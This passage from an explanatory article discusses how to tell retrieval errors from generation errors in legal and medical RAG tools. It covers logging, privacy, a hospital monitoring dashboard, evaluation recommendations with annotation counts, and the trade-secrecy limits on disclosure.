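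Outsiders can sometimes infer the cause of an error from a finished answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 legal questions to commercial RAG tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers, depending on the tool. They sorted the errors by whether the tool found poor sources, relied on a source that did not apply, accepted a false assumption in the question, or reasoned badly. In one case, a tool gave the "undue burden" test as the current constitutional standard for abortion laws, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. They could sort the errors because the tools linked to the cases they cited, and lawyers can usually establish which case should have decided a question. But the researchers could not see sources that the tools retrieved and did not cite, so some apparent retrieval failures may have been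 generator errors.

### Secret designs and missing logs

To tell retrieval errors from generation errors, an investigator has to know which passages the generator received. A useful log would record the search query, corpus version, ranked passages, full prompt, model version and answer. Without a log, the investigator can ask the question again, but the index or the model may have changed. This is a particular problem for web search, where a page can disappear or move down the ranking overnight.

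Privacy is probably a bigger obstacle than storage to logging retrieved passages. Clinicians' questions can contain details about patients, so a hospital would need to restrict access to the logs and decide how long to keep them. Sixteen passages of average length contain about 3,500 tokens, or roughly 14 kilobytes, so storing that many for each of a million questions would take about 14 gigabytes. A system that keeps old versions of its corpus could use far less space by storing only the passage identifiers.

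Even if a company keeps good logs, outsiders may never see them. In the dispute over clinical AI tools, nobody outside the companies could check what the tools had retrieved. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) describes a wider problem for the public, in which harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. A patient who skipped an appointment because of a liver-test summary might not know that the summary was wrong, or why.

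Another project in the AI Airlock pilot suggests a way to share logs without making them public. Newton's Tree, a UK company, tested a dashboard that monitors AI tools in hospitals. A manufacturer sees anonymised trends for its own product, the hospital can examine its own data in detail, and regulators see combined trends across products and sites. The dashboard tracks the quality of the input data, the AI's outputs, and how often staff agree with them. A version for RAG would also need to track retrieval, such as how often the search finds no relevant passage. MHRA notes that nobody has yet established how large a change in such measures should trigger action.

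### What developers could disclose

Kim and colleagues make three recommendations for evaluating medical RAG. Developers should compare a system with the same model without retrieval, using matching settings and questions typical of its intended use. They should measure each stage from search to answer. They should also choose modifications to fix diagnosed failures, then test the effects on both the faulty stage and the final answers. Outsiders would benefit from this testing only if developers also published the results.

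Some stages take much more work to measure than others. The table uses the numbers of expert judgments from Kim and colleagues' study of 200 questions.

| What developers would report | What readers could learn | Expert judgments in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of passages and coverage of required facts | How much of the evidence the search found | 30,784 |
| Precision and recall of cited passages | Whether the model cited the relevant passages | 26,032 |
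| Factuality of statements | How often the answers were wrong | 15,970 |
| Completeness | How often the answers left out required facts | 7,696 |

Expert annotation takes a lot of work. Annotators made about 154 judgments per question on the search results alone, because they compared each of 16 passages with every required fact. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with the no-retrieval baseline whenever the model, retriever, corpus or intended use changes. Full expert annotation each time would be impractical for a product that changes every month.

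Developers can reduce the cost considerably. If they change only the generator and the search still uses the original question, the same passages come back, so the existing relevance judgments remain valid. Kim and colleagues also suggest using automatic checks once developers have calibrated them against experts. The no-retrieval comparison needs no passage judgments. On multiple-choice questions, software can score both sets of answers, so the main cost is running the model a second time. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave out this baseline, even for a small company.

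Trade secrecy is a more serious objection for commercial tools. A company may have spent heavily on its corpus and ranking method, and publishing every retrieved passage could help competitors copy them. If a tool searches the web, revealing how it ranks pages could also help people push unreliable ones to the top. Publishers may also not allow a company to reproduce their articles.

These are good reasons to withhold some details, but not summary results. A company can report that its search found 60% of the required facts, or that retrieval raised accuracy by three points, without revealing how the search works. It can show complete logs to a regulator or auditor in confidence. The FDA already recommends that developers give clinicians adequate information about the sources behind a recommendation, even if the software is proprietary.

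Summary results from a company's own tests can still mislead if the company chooses easy questions. An independent evaluator could set the questions and keep them private, while the company supplies the retrieved passages and answers under a confidentiality agreement. No such arrangement covers the main clinical tools. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that there is still no framework for continually evaluating medical AI tools against general models and one another. A future framework that collects only final answers could rank the products but would not show whether their errors came from the search or the generator.
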